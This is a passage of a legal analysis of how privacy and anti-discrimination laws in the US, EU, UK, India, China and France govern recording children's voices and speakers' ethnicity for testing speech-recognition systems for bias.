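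The commission first proposed a wider phrase, "data derived from voice data". It dropped the phrase after many commenters objected that it would cover measurements that identify nobody and would hinder speech apps for children and disabled people. The commission still intended to cover biometric data that software has converted into a template or set of numbers that can identify someone. Speaker embeddings seem to fit, since Wiepert and colleagues used them to match nameless recordings to named people. An operator who deletes the audio but keeps the embeddings therefore probably still holds personal information, though a table of average word error rates would not count.

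Industry groups also asked the commission to cover only identifiers that a company actually uses for recognition. The commission refused, partly because a narrower rule would let operators stockpile the data for later use.

Whether COPPA covers an ethnicity label depends on who supplies it. If a child types the label into an app and the operator stores it with her recording, it is personal information. If her parent supplies it, COPPA still covers the recording but not the label, because the law governs only what operators collect from children.

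### When an operator needs a parent's consent

Operators normally need verifiable consent from a parent before they collect a child's personal information. The 2025 amendments added an exception for audio to the rule, which the commission had followed as policy since 2017. An operator may collect a recording of a child's voice without consent if it collects no other personal information, uses the recording only to respond to the child's request, does not disclose it and deletes it immediately afterwards. The operator must still describe the practice in its online privacy notice.

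The exception lets a smart speaker play the song a child asks for. It does not help a researcher measure word error rates, because that is a different purpose and requires keeping the recording long enough for someone to transcribe it.

An operator can do much more with a parent's consent, but it must let the parent agree to the collection and refuse disclosure to third parties, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. The Federal Trade Commission has stated that disclosing children's data to train or develop AI is never integral. An operator therefore needs separate consent from the parent to share recordings with another company for this purpose, which it may request along with consent to collection or later. One opponent argued that this requirement would hinder independent research, but the commission adopted it without an exception for researchers.

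Making recordings publicly available also counts as disclosure, so an operator needs this separate consent to publish a dataset. It must verify that the person who agreed is a parent, using a method such as a signed form, a call to trained staff or a check of identity documents. An email or text message with a follow-up confirmation is enough only if the operator discloses nothing.

The rule seems inconsistent on open release. The notice to parents must say if the operator plans to make the data public, which implies that parents can agree to this. But before releasing children's data to third parties, an operator must also take reasonable steps to check that they can keep it secure, and must get written assurances that they will, which is impossible with anonymous downloads. Operators can avoid this problem by requiring every recipient to sign an agreement.

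### Retention and the Alexa case

Operators may keep a child's data only as long as they reasonably need it for the specific purposes they collected it for. The amended rule explicitly forbids keeping the data indefinitely and requires operators to publish a written policy with a time limit for deletion. Companies asked for exceptions, for example to preserve game scores or to serve parents who had bought lifetime subscriptions, but the commission granted none.

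A company subject to COPPA must limit how long it keeps children's recordings, though it can choose a long period if it can justify one. The limit is awkward for a fairness test set, which is most useful when it stays the same for many years so that researchers can compare new systems with old ones. A parent can also ask for deletion at any time, and each deletion changes the test set slightly.

The best-known case about children's voices concerns Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa. In May 2023 the Federal Trade Commission announced a complaint alleging that Amazon kept children's recordings indefinitely unless a parent asked for deletion, and that even when a parent did ask, it failed to delete the transcripts from all its databases. More than 800,000 children had their own Alexa profiles, according to *FTC Announces $25 Million Fine Against Amazon for Kids' Privacy Violations*, an article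 by the US privacy advocacy group EPIC.

Amazon said it kept the recordings to respond to commands, let parents review them, and improve Alexa's speech recognition. The commission accepted that they were valuable to Amazon for training Alexa to understand children, whose speech patterns and accents differ from those of adults. Fairness researchers cite the same difference when they ask for children's recordings, but the commission saw the recordings' value to Amazon as a motive for breaking the law.

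Amazon settled for $25 million, at most about $31 per profile, and no court ruled on the allegations. The Justice Department's *Amazon Agrees to Injunctive Relief and $25 Million Civil Penalty* describes the order that a federal court entered in July 2023. Amazon had to delete children's profiles that had been inactive for 18 months, unless a parent asked to keep them. Under the terms the commission had announced, it also could not create or improve any product using voice data that a user had asked it to delete.

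The alleged violations in the case were indefinite retention, misleading statements and ignored deletion requests, so it does not show that COPPA forbids companies to train speech recognition on children's voices. When the commission amended the rule two years later, it confirmed that an operator may collect children's data for several purposes, including product improvement, if it tells parents and sets a date for deletion.

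Congress may extend these protections to teenagers. In March 2026 the Senate unanimously passed a bill to cover everyone under 17, according to *Children's Online Privacy in 2026* (2026), a review by the law firm Loeb & Loeb. In June the House voted 267 to 117 for its own package, which includes parts of that bill, according to Pillsbury (2026), another law firm. The two chambers still had to settle their differences in August (Hagen, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*, 2026). If Congress raises the age, the protections would cover everyone in the Sonos dataset's youngest band, 9 to 16, instead of only those under 13.

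### Voiceprints in Illinois, Texas and Washington

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 protects people of any age. A private organisation must tell a person in writing why it is collecting a voiceprint and for how long, and must obtain a signed release. A parent can sign for a child. The organisation may not sell the voiceprint, and must destroy it once it has served its purpose or within three years of the person's last contact, whichever comes first.

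The act does not define a voiceprint. Courts have distinguished voiceprints from ordinary recordings, so the act probably doesn't cover a researcher who only records and transcribes children. It is much more likely to cover one who computes speaker embeddings, which could include a researcher who only wants to check whether an attacker could re-identify the children, or whether all the files under one code come from the same child. In 2022 a federal judge allowed a customer to sue McDonald's over drive-through software that had allegedly extracted voiceprints from people's orders.

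Illinois stands out because people can sue without proving harm. The state's supreme court decided this in 2019 in a case about a 14-year-old whose thumbprint an amusement park had taken for a season pass. Damages are $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. Since 2024, someone whose data an organisation has collected repeatedly in the same way can recover damages only once.

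The act has no general research exemption, but it does not cover many universities. It does not apply to state and local government bodies, and federal courts have dismissed claims against three private universities, Bradley, DePaul and Northwestern, because their student lending makes them financial institutions under federal law. These exemptions do not extend to companies that work with the universities.

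Texas also protects voiceprints, but since January 2026 it has exempted their use in developing, training or evaluating AI, which helps fairness testers, unless the system is used to identify a particular person. Washington's 2017 biometric law excludes audio recordings, but its 2023 health privacy law covers recordings from which software can extract an identifying template. These differences may explain why Meta left residents of all three states out of Fair-Speech.

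### California's ban on training AI with pupils' data

On 10 September 2026 California's governor signed AB 1159, which tightens the state's privacy laws for schools and preschools. GovBuddy's *AB 1159* (2026), a page on a legislation-tracking site, has the full text. The law applies to operators who know that schools use their website or app, if it was designed or marketed for school use. Previously, the rules covered only services that were used mainly for schools and were both designed and marketed for them.

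The protected information expressly includes voice recordings, biometric information and demographic details. An operator may not train generative AI (AI that produces new content such as text or audio) or develop any AI system with information its service has gathered. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, "training" a generative AI system includes testing and validating it, if its developer does the work. A developer that tests whether its generative speech model understands Black pupils would therefore legally be training the model, but an independent laboratory running the same test would not.

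Another clause limits the ban by allowing operators to use the information to maintain, develop, improve or diagnose their own service. The maker of a reading app could probably use pupils' recordings to find out whether the app misreads certain accents, but could not use them to improve a speech model that it sells to car manufacturers. Whether it could retrain the AI inside the reading app is less clear, because the clause seems to allow this but the ban forbids it.

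AB 1159's research exception lifts only the ban on disclosure, not the ban on training AI. An operator may share pupils' data for legitimate research if the law requires it, or if the law allows it and a school district or the state education department directs the research. An operator may also use de-identified data to improve educational products, but only if nobody could reasonably link the data to a pupil, a school or a household, and the school may review the method. It will be hard to make recordings of real voices meet that standard.

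The law also bars operators from collecting information about a pupil's immigration status, sexual orientation or gender identity. It does not list ethnicity, so a school app could label a recording with the child's ethnicity, but a self-declared gender label may break the law.

Universities do not get the exemption they have under COPPA. The definition of an operator excludes schools and education departments but not nonprofits, so a university that runs a reading app for schools appears to be covered. A pupil who suffers actual damage can sue for at least $500 per violation, after giving the operator 60 days to fix the problem.

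The rules for schools and preschools should take effect on 1 January 2027, the usual date for California laws signed the year before. The official digest gives a date of 1 July 2027 only for the new chapter on college students, though GovBuddy's summary gives it for the whole law. Unions of teachers and nurses supported the bill, and the California Chamber of Commerce and the technology lobby group TechNet opposed it (Echelman, 2026, *Tech companies are selling kids' data*).

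### Europe and the United Kingdom

Article 8 of the GDPR, the regulation's best-known rule on children, rarely applies to speech research. It covers only online services that are offered directly to children and rely on consent as their legal basis. For children under 16, a parent must give or authorise that consent. Countries may lower the age, but not below 13. The age is 16 in Germany, 15 in France and 13 in Belgium. The service must make reasonable efforts to check that the person who agreed is a parent.

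Article 8 of the GDPR covers online services offered to children, so it could apply to a website that asks them to donate their voices, but it does not apply to a researcher who records pupils in a classroom. The rest of the GDPR still applies to her because a recording of an identifiable child is personal data however she made it. National law determines who can consent on the child's behalf.

A speech researcher may not need consent under data protection law. A public university can often rely on its public task instead, and a company on its legitimate interests, although the company must give particular weight to a child's interests. An ethics committee will usually require a parent's permission anyway, so families may sign a form that meets an ethical requirement but is not the legal basis for holding the data.

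The GDPR relaxes several duties for scientific research, including privately funded work. Researchers may reuse data collected for another purpose, keep data for longer, and refuse a deletion request that would seriously impair the research. In return, Article 89 requires safeguards. Researchers should hold no more data than they need, replace names with codes where possible, and use anonymous data if it would serve the purpose equally well. Labelling speakers by ethnicity needs a further justification under Article 9.

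The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and lets children consent to online services' use of their data from age 13. Since February 2026, under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, UK law has expressly counted commercial work as scientific research. People may also consent to an area of research when its exact purposes are not yet known. Researchers cannot rely on these relaxed rules if their work is likely to cause substantial damage or distress. A separate code requires online services that under-18s are likely to use to put children's interests first. It covers a connected toy but not a researcher's visit to a school.

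### India and China

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 treats everyone under 18 as a child. Organisations need verifiable consent from a parent before processing a child's data, and may not track children or aim advertising at them. Rules issued in November 2025 give organisations until May 2027 to prepare.

India's research exemption is the widest in the table. The act does not apply to processing that is necessary for research if nobody uses the data to make a decision about a particular person and the researchers follow set standards. These standards include collecting only necessary data and keeping them secure. A fairness test could easily meet the condition about decisions, because it produces error rates for groups. A commercial laboratory could also use the exemption, but publishing the recordings would be hard to reconcile with the duty to keep them secure.

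China's Personal Information Protection Law treats all data about children under 14 as sensitive, requires a parent's consent and has no general research exemption. China's Civil Code also extends its rules on portraits to voices, so publishing a recognisable voice can infringe a personal right as well as data protection law.

### Two hundred eight-year-olds

Suppose a university and a company jointly record 200 eight-year-olds reading aloud at school. They replace the names with codes and want to publish the audio for anyone to download.

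In the United States, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) does not apply if university staff record children with their own recorders, because nobody has collected anything online from a child. A company that receives a copy does not become subject to COPPA for that reason alone. The researchers would still have to follow state law and, if the project has federal funding, get an ethics board's approval. With the parents' permission, they could probably publish the recordings.

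If the pupils read into the company's app instead, the company needs verifiable consent for the recording and separate consent for publication. Suppose 150 families accept both, 30 accept only the recording and 20 refuse. The company may collect 180 children's recordings but publish only 150, and the researchers should check whether the 50 children left out of the published data come disproportionately from one group. The company must also set a date for deleting its own copy and address its duty to obtain written assurances from recipients. The maximum penalty is $53,088 per violation, so if a court counted one violation per child, the limit for all 200 children would be about $10.6 million.

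A school may authorise an operator to collect children's data in the parents' place only if the parents have given it permission to act for them, according to ArentFox Schiff's law-firm note *FTC Clarifies Impact of COPPA in the Educational Setting*. The commission's guidance limits this to services for the school's own educational use, which does not include publishing a dataset. The commission proposed writing its policy on schools into the 2025 rule, but left it out to avoid a conflict with planned changes to federal rules on pupils' records.

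Recording at an Illinois school could also expose the company to damages if anyone computes speaker embeddings without signed releases. At $1,000 to $5,000 per child, the damages could total $200,000 to $1 million. From January 2027, California's AB 1159 would bar the company from publishing recordings from an app it runs for schools. The company could share them with the university for research only at the direction of a school district or the state education department. AB 1159 would probably not apply if university staff made the recordings separately, without using a school app.

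In the EU, the GDPR covers both versions of the project, so it makes little difference what kind of organization makes the recordings. If the university and the company decide together why and how to use the recordings, a family can hold either of them responsible. Even with consent from all 200 families, the partners would have to explain why the research needs open publication when sharing with approved researchers would serve it almost as well. If they relied on consent and a parent later withdrew it, they would have to take reasonable steps to tell others using the published recording about the withdrawal, without knowing who had downloaded it. The UK rules lead to much the same result. In India, the project could probably use the research exemption to make the recordings and test software on them, but not to publish them.

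The American team that uses its own recorders therefore has the clearest route to publishing its recordings openly, although they would be as easy to match to a child's voice as those from the app.

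## When does European Union law allow ethnicity to be recorded alongside a voice?

EU law lets a researcher record a speaker's ethnicity if the speaker explicitly agrees, or if an EU or national law specifically permits it. Since July 2026, the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has given such permission to organisations that test AI systems for bias. Its conditions suit a company that checks its own software in private much better than a research group that wants to share a dataset.

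### The ban and its exceptions

Article 9 of the GDPR forbids organisations from processing data "revealing racial or ethnic origin", which includes collecting, storing or sharing it. The ban also covers other sensitive data, including biometric data used to identify someone. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of an organisation's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Article 9 of the GDPR does not list age or gender, although EU discrimination law protects both. Of the labels a fairness study might use, only ethnicity and health details therefore need an Article 9 exception as well as an ordinary legal basis, such as a university's public task.

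| Exception | What it requires | Can it support a shared dataset? |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit consent | A clear statement from each speaker or, for a young child, from a parent | Yes, if the speakers agreed to that kind of sharing |
| Substantial public interest | An EU or national law that permits the use and sets safeguards | Not under Article 4a of the AI Act |
| Scientific research | An EU or national law that permits the use and sets safeguards | Depends on the country |

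Explicit consent is the most practical exception for speech research, because the speakers are usually volunteers. They must agree freely, know what they are agreeing to and state their agreement clearly, for example by signing a sentence that mentions ethnicity. Consent must also be specific, which is hard to reconcile with a licence that lets anyone use the recordings for anything, as Common Voice's does. Fair-Speech's licence fits this requirement better because it forbids users to build models that predict the labels. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, accepts in its 2020 guidelines that people may consent to a broad area of research, but calls for closer scrutiny when special category data are involved. EU countries may also decide that consent cannot lift the ban.

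A team can rely on public interest or scientific research only if the EU or a national parliament has passed a law that is proportionate to its aim and protects the people concerned. Germany's research provision, for instance, lets researchers use special category data without consent if their interest clearly outweighs the person's, but normally requires consent before they publish it. A university might therefore be allowed to keep ethnicity labels without consent but not to put them on a website.

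### Does an accent already reveal ethnic origin?

Leaving out the ethnicity label may not be enough to avoid Article 9, because listeners often guess a speaker's background from an accent and the Court of Justice of the EU has interpreted "revealing" broadly.

The leading case, C-184/20, began when the head of a publicly funded organisation in Lithuania did not file a declaration of private interests. An ethics commission would have published the declaration online, with the name of the person's spouse or partner. In August 2022 the court held that publishing a partner's name is processing special category data, because a reader can deduce the person's sexual orientation from it even if it is not stated.

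The court went further in two later judgments. In a 2023 case about Facebook's tracking of its users on other websites, it held that Article 9 can apply regardless of whether the information revealed is correct or the company wanted to learn it. In 2024 it decided that a probable inference is enough, so a customer's online order for pharmacy medicines is health data even though the customer may be buying them for someone else.

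These rulings suggest that a recording of a strong minority accent can reveal the speaker's ethnic origin. A listener's wrong guess does not take the recording outside Article 9.

Taken literally, the same reasoning would cover almost every surname, photograph and phone call. The GDPR's preamble supports a narrower reading, since it states that photographs should not systematically count as special category data, although most show skin colour. Under the EDPB's guidelines on video cameras, which predate the Lithuanian judgment, footage of someone in a wheelchair is not health data in itself, but Article 9 applies once an organisation analyses the footage to deduce such information. None of the three judgments concerned a voice, so it remains unclear whether the ban covers an ordinary recording of accented speech.

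Researchers who sort speakers by accent to find out how software treats a minority are using accent to infer ethnicity, so Article 9 probably applies even on the EDPB's narrower view. It probably also applies to some labels that seem harmless. If a dataset records that a child in Berlin has Turkish as a first language, most readers will infer her family's origin. A team that records first language instead of ethnicity should therefore still ask for explicit consent.

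Recording free conversation can also bring ordinary speech under the ban. In the Facebook case the court held that if an organisation collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at that moment, the ban covers the whole set if it contains even one sensitive item. A child who chats for ten minutes may mention a mosque, a sick brother or her parents' politics, and researchers can't filter this out while they record. A script is therefore legally safer as well.

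### When a voice counts as biometric data

The GDPR defines biometric data as personal data that result from specific technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics and that allow or confirm unique identification. Article 9 bans their use only if the purpose is to identify a person uniquely. Playing a recording, transcribing it and scoring it for word errors does not meet that test, even though the voice could identify the speaker.

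Speaker embeddings come much closer to the biometric data that Article 9 covers. The EDPB's 2021 guidelines on voice assistants treat voice data as inherently biometric, but apply Article 9 on that ground only when an organisation uses the data to identify someone. A June draft from the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate laws, divides such uses into two kinds (*Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament*, 2026). Identification searches a database for a match to one person, and verification compares a person's data with the identity they claim.

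A team that matches unnamed recordings against named ones to test the risk of re-identification is trying to identify speakers, so it should assume that Article 9 applies. Checking that all the files under one code come from the same child resembles verification, although the code is not a name and the child does not claim an identity. Software that separates a pupil's speech from the teacher's may also compute embeddings, but it only has to tell two voices apart, and that is hard to describe as unique identification.

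The AI Act defines biometric data more broadly than the GDPR does, because it leaves out the requirement that the data allow or confirm identification (annotated text at artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 4a*). A voice measurement can therefore be biometric under the AI Act but not under the GDPR.

Since February 2025 the AI Act has prohibited AI systems that sort individuals by their biometric data to infer their race, which matters to any team that wants software to fill in missing ethnicity labels. The prohibition exempts the labelling of lawfully acquired biometric datasets. This exemption may allow fairness work, but the team would still need an exception under Article 9 of the GDPR for the inferred labels.

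### Does the ban prevent bias testing?

Marvin van Bekkum and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, legal scholars at Radboud University, argued in 2023 that the GDPR often stops organisations from finding out whether their AI systems discriminate. Van Bekkum's *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (2025) illustrates this with a bank that uses AI to decide on mortgages. The system may reject applicants of one ethnicity more often even though the bank never recorded ethnicity, because a postcode can stand in for it. To find out, the bank has to know the applicants' ethnicity. It can ask for explicit consent, but that consent would often be invalid, since someone who needs a mortgage may fear that refusing will count against them. The other relevant exceptions require a law, and van Bekkum knew of no national law in Europe that allowed the use of sensitive data to correct bias in AI.

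This difficulty has affected real audits. A Dutch organisation that examined the national student finance agency's system for detecting grant fraud lacked sensitive data, so it tested for bias against groups that discrimination law does not protect. Van Bekkum accepts that such a test can give a first impression, but not that it can establish discrimination against a particular ethnic group.

The argument is weaker for speech recognition than for mortgages. The bank has to test decisions about its own applicants, who depend on it, while a speech team can recruit people who do not depend on it and pay them to read a script for an hour. These volunteers can refuse freely, so their consent is more likely to be valid. But people reading a script do not sound like customers shouting at a smart speaker in a noisy kitchen, and a company that wants to measure errors on its customers' real requests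 is in much the same position as the bank.

The main argument for an exception is that biased software harms people. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions, accept this point in *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026). They write that using sensitive data to look for bias creates risks for the people whose data is used, but that undetected bias may pose a wider risk to everyone whose data the system later processes, and even to society as a whole.

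Opponents of an exception point out that any stored ethnicity data can leak, and that a later owner or government may use it for something else. Some people object to a company keeping such records at all. Companies might also use bias testing as a pretext for collecting data they want for other reasons, and running a test does not oblige them to fix any bias they find.

An exception that allows customers' ethnicity to be recorded alongside their speech adds risk and little knowledge if consenting volunteers are a good enough substitute. A narrow exception with strict safeguards, which the EU has chosen to create, is easier to defend when they are not.

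### Who may use Article 4a

Article 10(5) of the original 2024 AI Act allowed the use of sensitive data to counter bias, but only by providers of high-risk systems. The Dutch human rights institute had told the dating app Breeze that it could and should adjust its algorithm to prevent discrimination. Van Bekkum notes that Breeze still lacked the exception it needed to use sensitive data, because the Act does not class dating apps as high-risk.

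*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which the European Parliament and the Council adopted on 8 July 2026, deleted Article 10(5) and inserted Article 4a. The change took effect on 27 July, six days before Article 10(5) was due to apply, so no company ever used it. Article 4a covers providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, even free of charge. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for anything other than a personal, non-professional activity. Article 4a gives Breeze a possible legal route.

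High-risk systems include many used in education, employment, essential services and law enforcement, but not voice-controlled music players. Software that scores how well pupils read aloud is probably high-risk, because the education category covers systems that evaluate learning outcomes.

For providers of high-risk systems, Article 4a refers to the duty in Article 10 to examine training, validation and test datasets for bias. Van Bekkum concluded from the same reference in the old text that such providers may look for bias only in the datasets they use for development, not for bias that emerges when someone uses the system in a new setting. The duty will apply from 2 December 2027 for most of the listed uses, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The permission already applies so that providers can prepare.

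Everyone else, including deployers of high-risk systems, must show that the suspected bias is likely to affect people's health or safety, harm their fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. Speech software that transcribes emergency calls or medical notes should meet this test. It is less clear that a voice-controlled music player would. The EU's directive on racial equality covers goods and services offered to the public, so software that works much worse for some ethnic groups could amount to indirect discrimination, but a regulator may not consider a misheard song title serious enough.

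### Does a university group qualify?

The AI Act excludes AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. It also excludes research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, apart from tests in real-world conditions. These exclusions free researchers from the Act's duties but also appear to remove its permissions. If the Act does not apply to a university's experimental model for children's speech, the university cannot easily rely on Article 4a to record the children's ethnicity.

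The position differs if the group tests a commercial service such as the five that Koenecke and colleagues compared. Those systems are already on the market and were not built solely for research, so the exclusions do not clearly apply. The researchers could also count as deployers because they use the software in their professional work. Article 4a permits the use of sensitive data "to ensure bias detection and correction", but outsiders can only report bias in Amazon's model, not correct it, and it is unclear whether reporting is enough to meet that condition.

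A university that offers its own speech recognition to schools becomes a provider and can use Article 4a for that system. A team that only collects and distributes recordings is neither a provider nor a deployer. According to van Bekkum, neither is a student who builds a system for personal use. The people most likely to create a public fairness dataset are therefore the least able to use Article 4a, and will have to rely on explicit consent or a research law in their own country.

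### The six conditions

Anyone who relies on Article 4a must meet all six of its conditions as well as the GDPR's ordinary requirements. The table shows how these conditions apply to a company that privately tests its own speech recognition and to a dataset that several organisations share.

| Condition | Private test | Shared fairness dataset |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, cannot do the job | Possible to show | Possible to show |
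| (b) Technical limits on re-use, and state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation | Possible | Hard, since a licence is only a promise |
| (c) Strict, documented control of access, and confidentiality duties for those who have it | Possible | Impossible for open downloads |
| (d) No transmission to other parties and no access by them | Possible, though contractors are a problem | Not met |
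| (e) Deletion once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first | Possible, but each later test needs new data | Not met if the dataset is permanent |
| (f) Written reasons why sensitive data were strictly necessary and other data would not do | Possible | Possible |

Condition (a) requires a company to consider alternatives first, including synthetic speech. The company could rule out anonymised recordings by citing the VoicePrivacy tests, where altering the voice distorted the error rates.

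A company also has to show that using sensitive data is strictly necessary. Van Bekkum reads the Court of Justice's case law as requiring that no less intrusive measure would serve the purpose. He cites the 2010 *Schecke* case, in which the court found that the EU could have met its aim with less intrusion on the people whose farm subsidies it had published. A data protection authority could similarly reason that a company has no strict need to label its customers by ethnicity if testing with paid, consenting volunteers would reveal the gap. Article 4a would then be useful mainly where volunteers' speech differs too much from customers' speech.

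Under condition (b), a team can replace names with codes and keep the ethnicity labels in a separate file. Technical limits on re-use go further than a contract. For example, the team could keep the data on a machine that runs speech recognition and returns only the error rate for each group, so that staff cannot copy the recordings into a training set. Condition (c) adds a log of who opened the data and when.

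Condition (d) is the main obstacle to sharing. It makes no exception for approved researchers who sign an agreement, so it seems to rule out restricted access as well as open release. It may also affect private tests. The GDPR distinguishes a processor, which handles data on an organisation's instructions, from a third party, but Article 4a mentions only "other parties". If that includes contractors, a company that hired a firm to recruit and record speakers, as Sonos did, could not rely on Article 4a. A similar European project would do better to ask for explicit consent.

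Condition (d) also complicates tests of somebody else's cloud service. A company can send the audio to the service, keep the ethnicity labels on its own computers and calculate the error rates there. But if a recording of an accent is itself special category data, sending it breaks the condition.

A ban on sharing protects each speaker, but it can lead companies to record the ethnicity of more people. Suppose a company wants to compare five ethnic groups and needs 35 speakers in each, the size that Herron and colleagues' formula gives for a gap of ten percentage points, or 175 people in total. Ten companies that may not share will record 1,750 people in ten separate stores, where one common dataset would have needed 175. Outsiders will also be unable to compare the results, because each company will have tested different voices.

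Condition (e) is awkward because nobody can say exactly when a bias has been corrected. If a gap of 16 points falls to 4, the company may argue that it is still working on the rest and keep the labels until the end of the retention period. If it deletes them, it will have to recruit speakers again when it releases a new model, since an update can reopen the gap. The duty to delete covers special category data, so a company may be able to keep the recordings without the ethnicity labels if the voices do not reveal ethnicity themselves.

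These conditions bind only organisations that rely on Article 4a. Speakers can still give explicit consent under the GDPR to a dataset that approved teams will share for years. The Council's draft of June 2026 treats the GDPR's exceptions and the AI Act's provision as alternatives. A company could therefore keep a closed set of labelled customer recordings under Article 4a and contribute to a shared set of volunteers' recordings, as long as it does not move data from the closed set to the shared one.

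### What changed after the regulators' opinion

The European Commission's November 2025 proposal was looser than the original AI Act, which allowed the use of sensitive data only where strictly necessary. The proposal would have let providers of high-risk systems use such data where "necessary", and other organisations where "necessary and proportionate".

In their joint opinion of 20 January 2026, the EDPB and EDPS supported the wider permission in principle, because no list of high-risk systems can include every system that might harm people. But they asked the legislators to restore the strict necessity requirement for everyone and, for systems that are not high-risk, to limit the permission to cases where the bias could have sufficiently serious effects. They wanted the law to give examples of such cases and to say whether it created a duty to test for bias or only a permission. They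 also stressed that data protection authorities should be the main supervisors of this use of data.

The legislators followed much of this advice. By spring both the Council and the Parliament had restored the strict necessity test and ruled out any new duty, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). They reached a provisional agreement on 7 May, and the Parliament approved the text by 423 votes to 57, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. The final article does not use the phrase "sufficiently serious", but its list of harms serves a similar purpose. The preamble's one example, tools that assess applications for public permits or licences, gives speech developers little guidance.

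The maker of a general-purpose dictation app may record ethnicity to look for bias, but the AI Act does not require it to do so. A company that would rather not know how its software performs for minority speakers can therefore choose not to collect the data.

### The proposal to amend the GDPR

Alongside the changes to the AI Act, the Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR, which are still under negotiation. As first proposed, they would have narrowed the definition of personal data, so that data with codes instead of names would fall outside the GDPR for an organisation that could not realistically identify the people. That could have made coded speech recordings much easier to share.

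The national governments rejected this change early. In March 2026 the digital rights network EDRi (2026) reported that the Council's draft had deleted the new definition, though it worried that the replacement explanatory text could still encourage too generous a reading. According to the June draft, data can be impersonal for one organisation but become personal when that organisation passes them to someone with the means to identify the people concerned. Publishing coded recordings makes them available to people who can match voices, so the publisher would probably remain bound by the GDPR.

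The proposal would also add an exception to Article 9 for special category data that end up in AI datasets by accident. According to Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, the data protection authorities wanted amendments to clarify the exception's scope and its relationship to the AI Act. In comments circulated by the Council of the EU, Latvia objected that an exception for a single technology would undermine the GDPR's technological neutrality.

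This exception would not help a team that records ethnicity on purpose. The June draft limits it to "incidental and residual" data that the developer did not intend to process and took steps to avoid. It gives voice as an example of data that fall outside the exception when someone uses them beyond those limits. Developers who need such data would have to use the existing Article 9 exceptions or the AI Act's provision on bias. The draft would, however, count detecting and removing bias in a company's favour when the company weighs its legitimate interests against people's rights. This concerns the ordinary legal basis for using a recording, so the company would still need an Article 9 exception for the ethnicity label.

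The Council agreed its position on the Digital Omnibus on 21 October 2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the position keeps the GDPR's definition of personal data, adds rules on pseudonymisation, and includes safeguards for sensitive data in AI training and for biometric verification. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, according to Rudl (2026) in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, published by the German news site netzpolitik.org. The two sides can begin negotiating the final text only after Parliament settles its own position, which it expects to do in February 2027.

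## How do France and other countries restrict data on ethnicity?

The GDPR sets the same default ban on ethnicity data in every EU country, but much else depends on national law. A researcher in London can ask volunteers to pick their ethnic group from a list, but doing so in Paris would conflict with the French constitution as the authorities interpret it, even if every volunteer had signed a consent form. France objects to sorting people into predefined ethnic or racial groups, not to all statistics on origin. Its statistics office has long published figures on immigrants and their children.

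### The decision of 15 November 2007

Article 1 of the French constitution promises all citizens equality before the law "without distinction of origin, race or religion". French courts have tended to read this as a reason for the state not to recognise groups at all. *Race judicata* (Möschel, 2009) cites two precedents from the Constitutional Council, which reviews French statutes. The Council rejected a law's reference to the "people of Corsica" in 1991 and parts of a European charter on minority languages in 1999.

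The dispute over statistics grew out of work by the CNIL, France's data protection authority. According to a document published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, a CNIL working group held more than sixty hearings between November 2006 and February 2007, with researchers, unions, employers and religious representatives among others. One of the CNIL's ten recommendations was to change the data protection law of 1978 to make research on diversity and discrimination easier. Two members of parliament who also sat on the CNIL then added an amendment to an immigration bill. Existing law required researchers to get the consent of the people they studied, and the amendment would have let the CNIL authorise a study without that consent.

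The Constitutional Council struck the amendment down because it had no real connection with immigration law. Although that was enough to decide the matter, the Council added that studies of diversity of origin, discrimination and integration may use objective data but cannot rest on ethnic origin or race without infringing Article 1. Möschel points out that the Council did not explain whether it meant the equality of citizens or the indivisibility of the Republic, both of which Article 1 proclaims.

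It is debatable whether the remark is legally binding. The Council's decisions and the reasoning needed to support them bind French authorities, but the Council did not need the remark to reach its decision because the amendment had already failed on procedural grounds. The CNIL and the statistics office have nevertheless treated the remark as binding since.

The official commentary on the decision gives a person's name, geographic origin and earlier nationality as examples of objective data, and says researchers may also use subjective data, such as a "feeling of belonging". Möschel finds this hard to follow, because the Council rejects ethnic origin for not being objective and then accepts something plainly subjective. The distinction makes more sense if the Council objects to a predefined list of groups. According to *Ethnic-based statistics*, a page by the national statistics office,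 Insee, the commentary describes an "ethno-racial classification" defined in advance as unconstitutional. A woman who writes that she feels Breton and Algerian is describing herself in her own words, whereas one who has to choose between "White", "Black" and "Arab" is limited to groups chosen by whoever wrote the form.

### What French researchers may ask

Insee regularly records people's country of birth, nationality at birth and current nationality, and uses them to work out who is an immigrant. Some of its surveys also ask where the respondent's parents were born, which identifies the children of immigrants. Before such a survey, Insee must seek the opinion of the National Council for Statistical Information and declare the project to the CNIL, whose authorisation it sometimes needs.

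Insee's account of the rules is not quite consistent, because it lists data that "directly or indirectly" indicate ethnic origin as forbidden but permits surnames, which often indicate it. In practice, the authorities seem to care more about how researchers group people than about what a reader could infer about their origins.

France allows some data collection on people's origins. The best-known French survey to do this is Trajectories and Origins, which Insee runs with Ined, the national institute for demographic research. The first round, in 2008 and 2009, asked about discrimination, religion and feelings of belonging, and told respondents that they could refuse to answer. Ined's *Trajectoires et Origines 2* (2026) presents the second round, which also covers schooling, careers and experiences of racism. In May, RTL's *En France, une personne sur trois est immigrée, enfant d'immigrés,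 ou petit-enfant d'immigrés* (2026) reported Ined and Insee's finding that a third of people aged 18 to 59 are immigrants or the children or grandchildren of immigrants.

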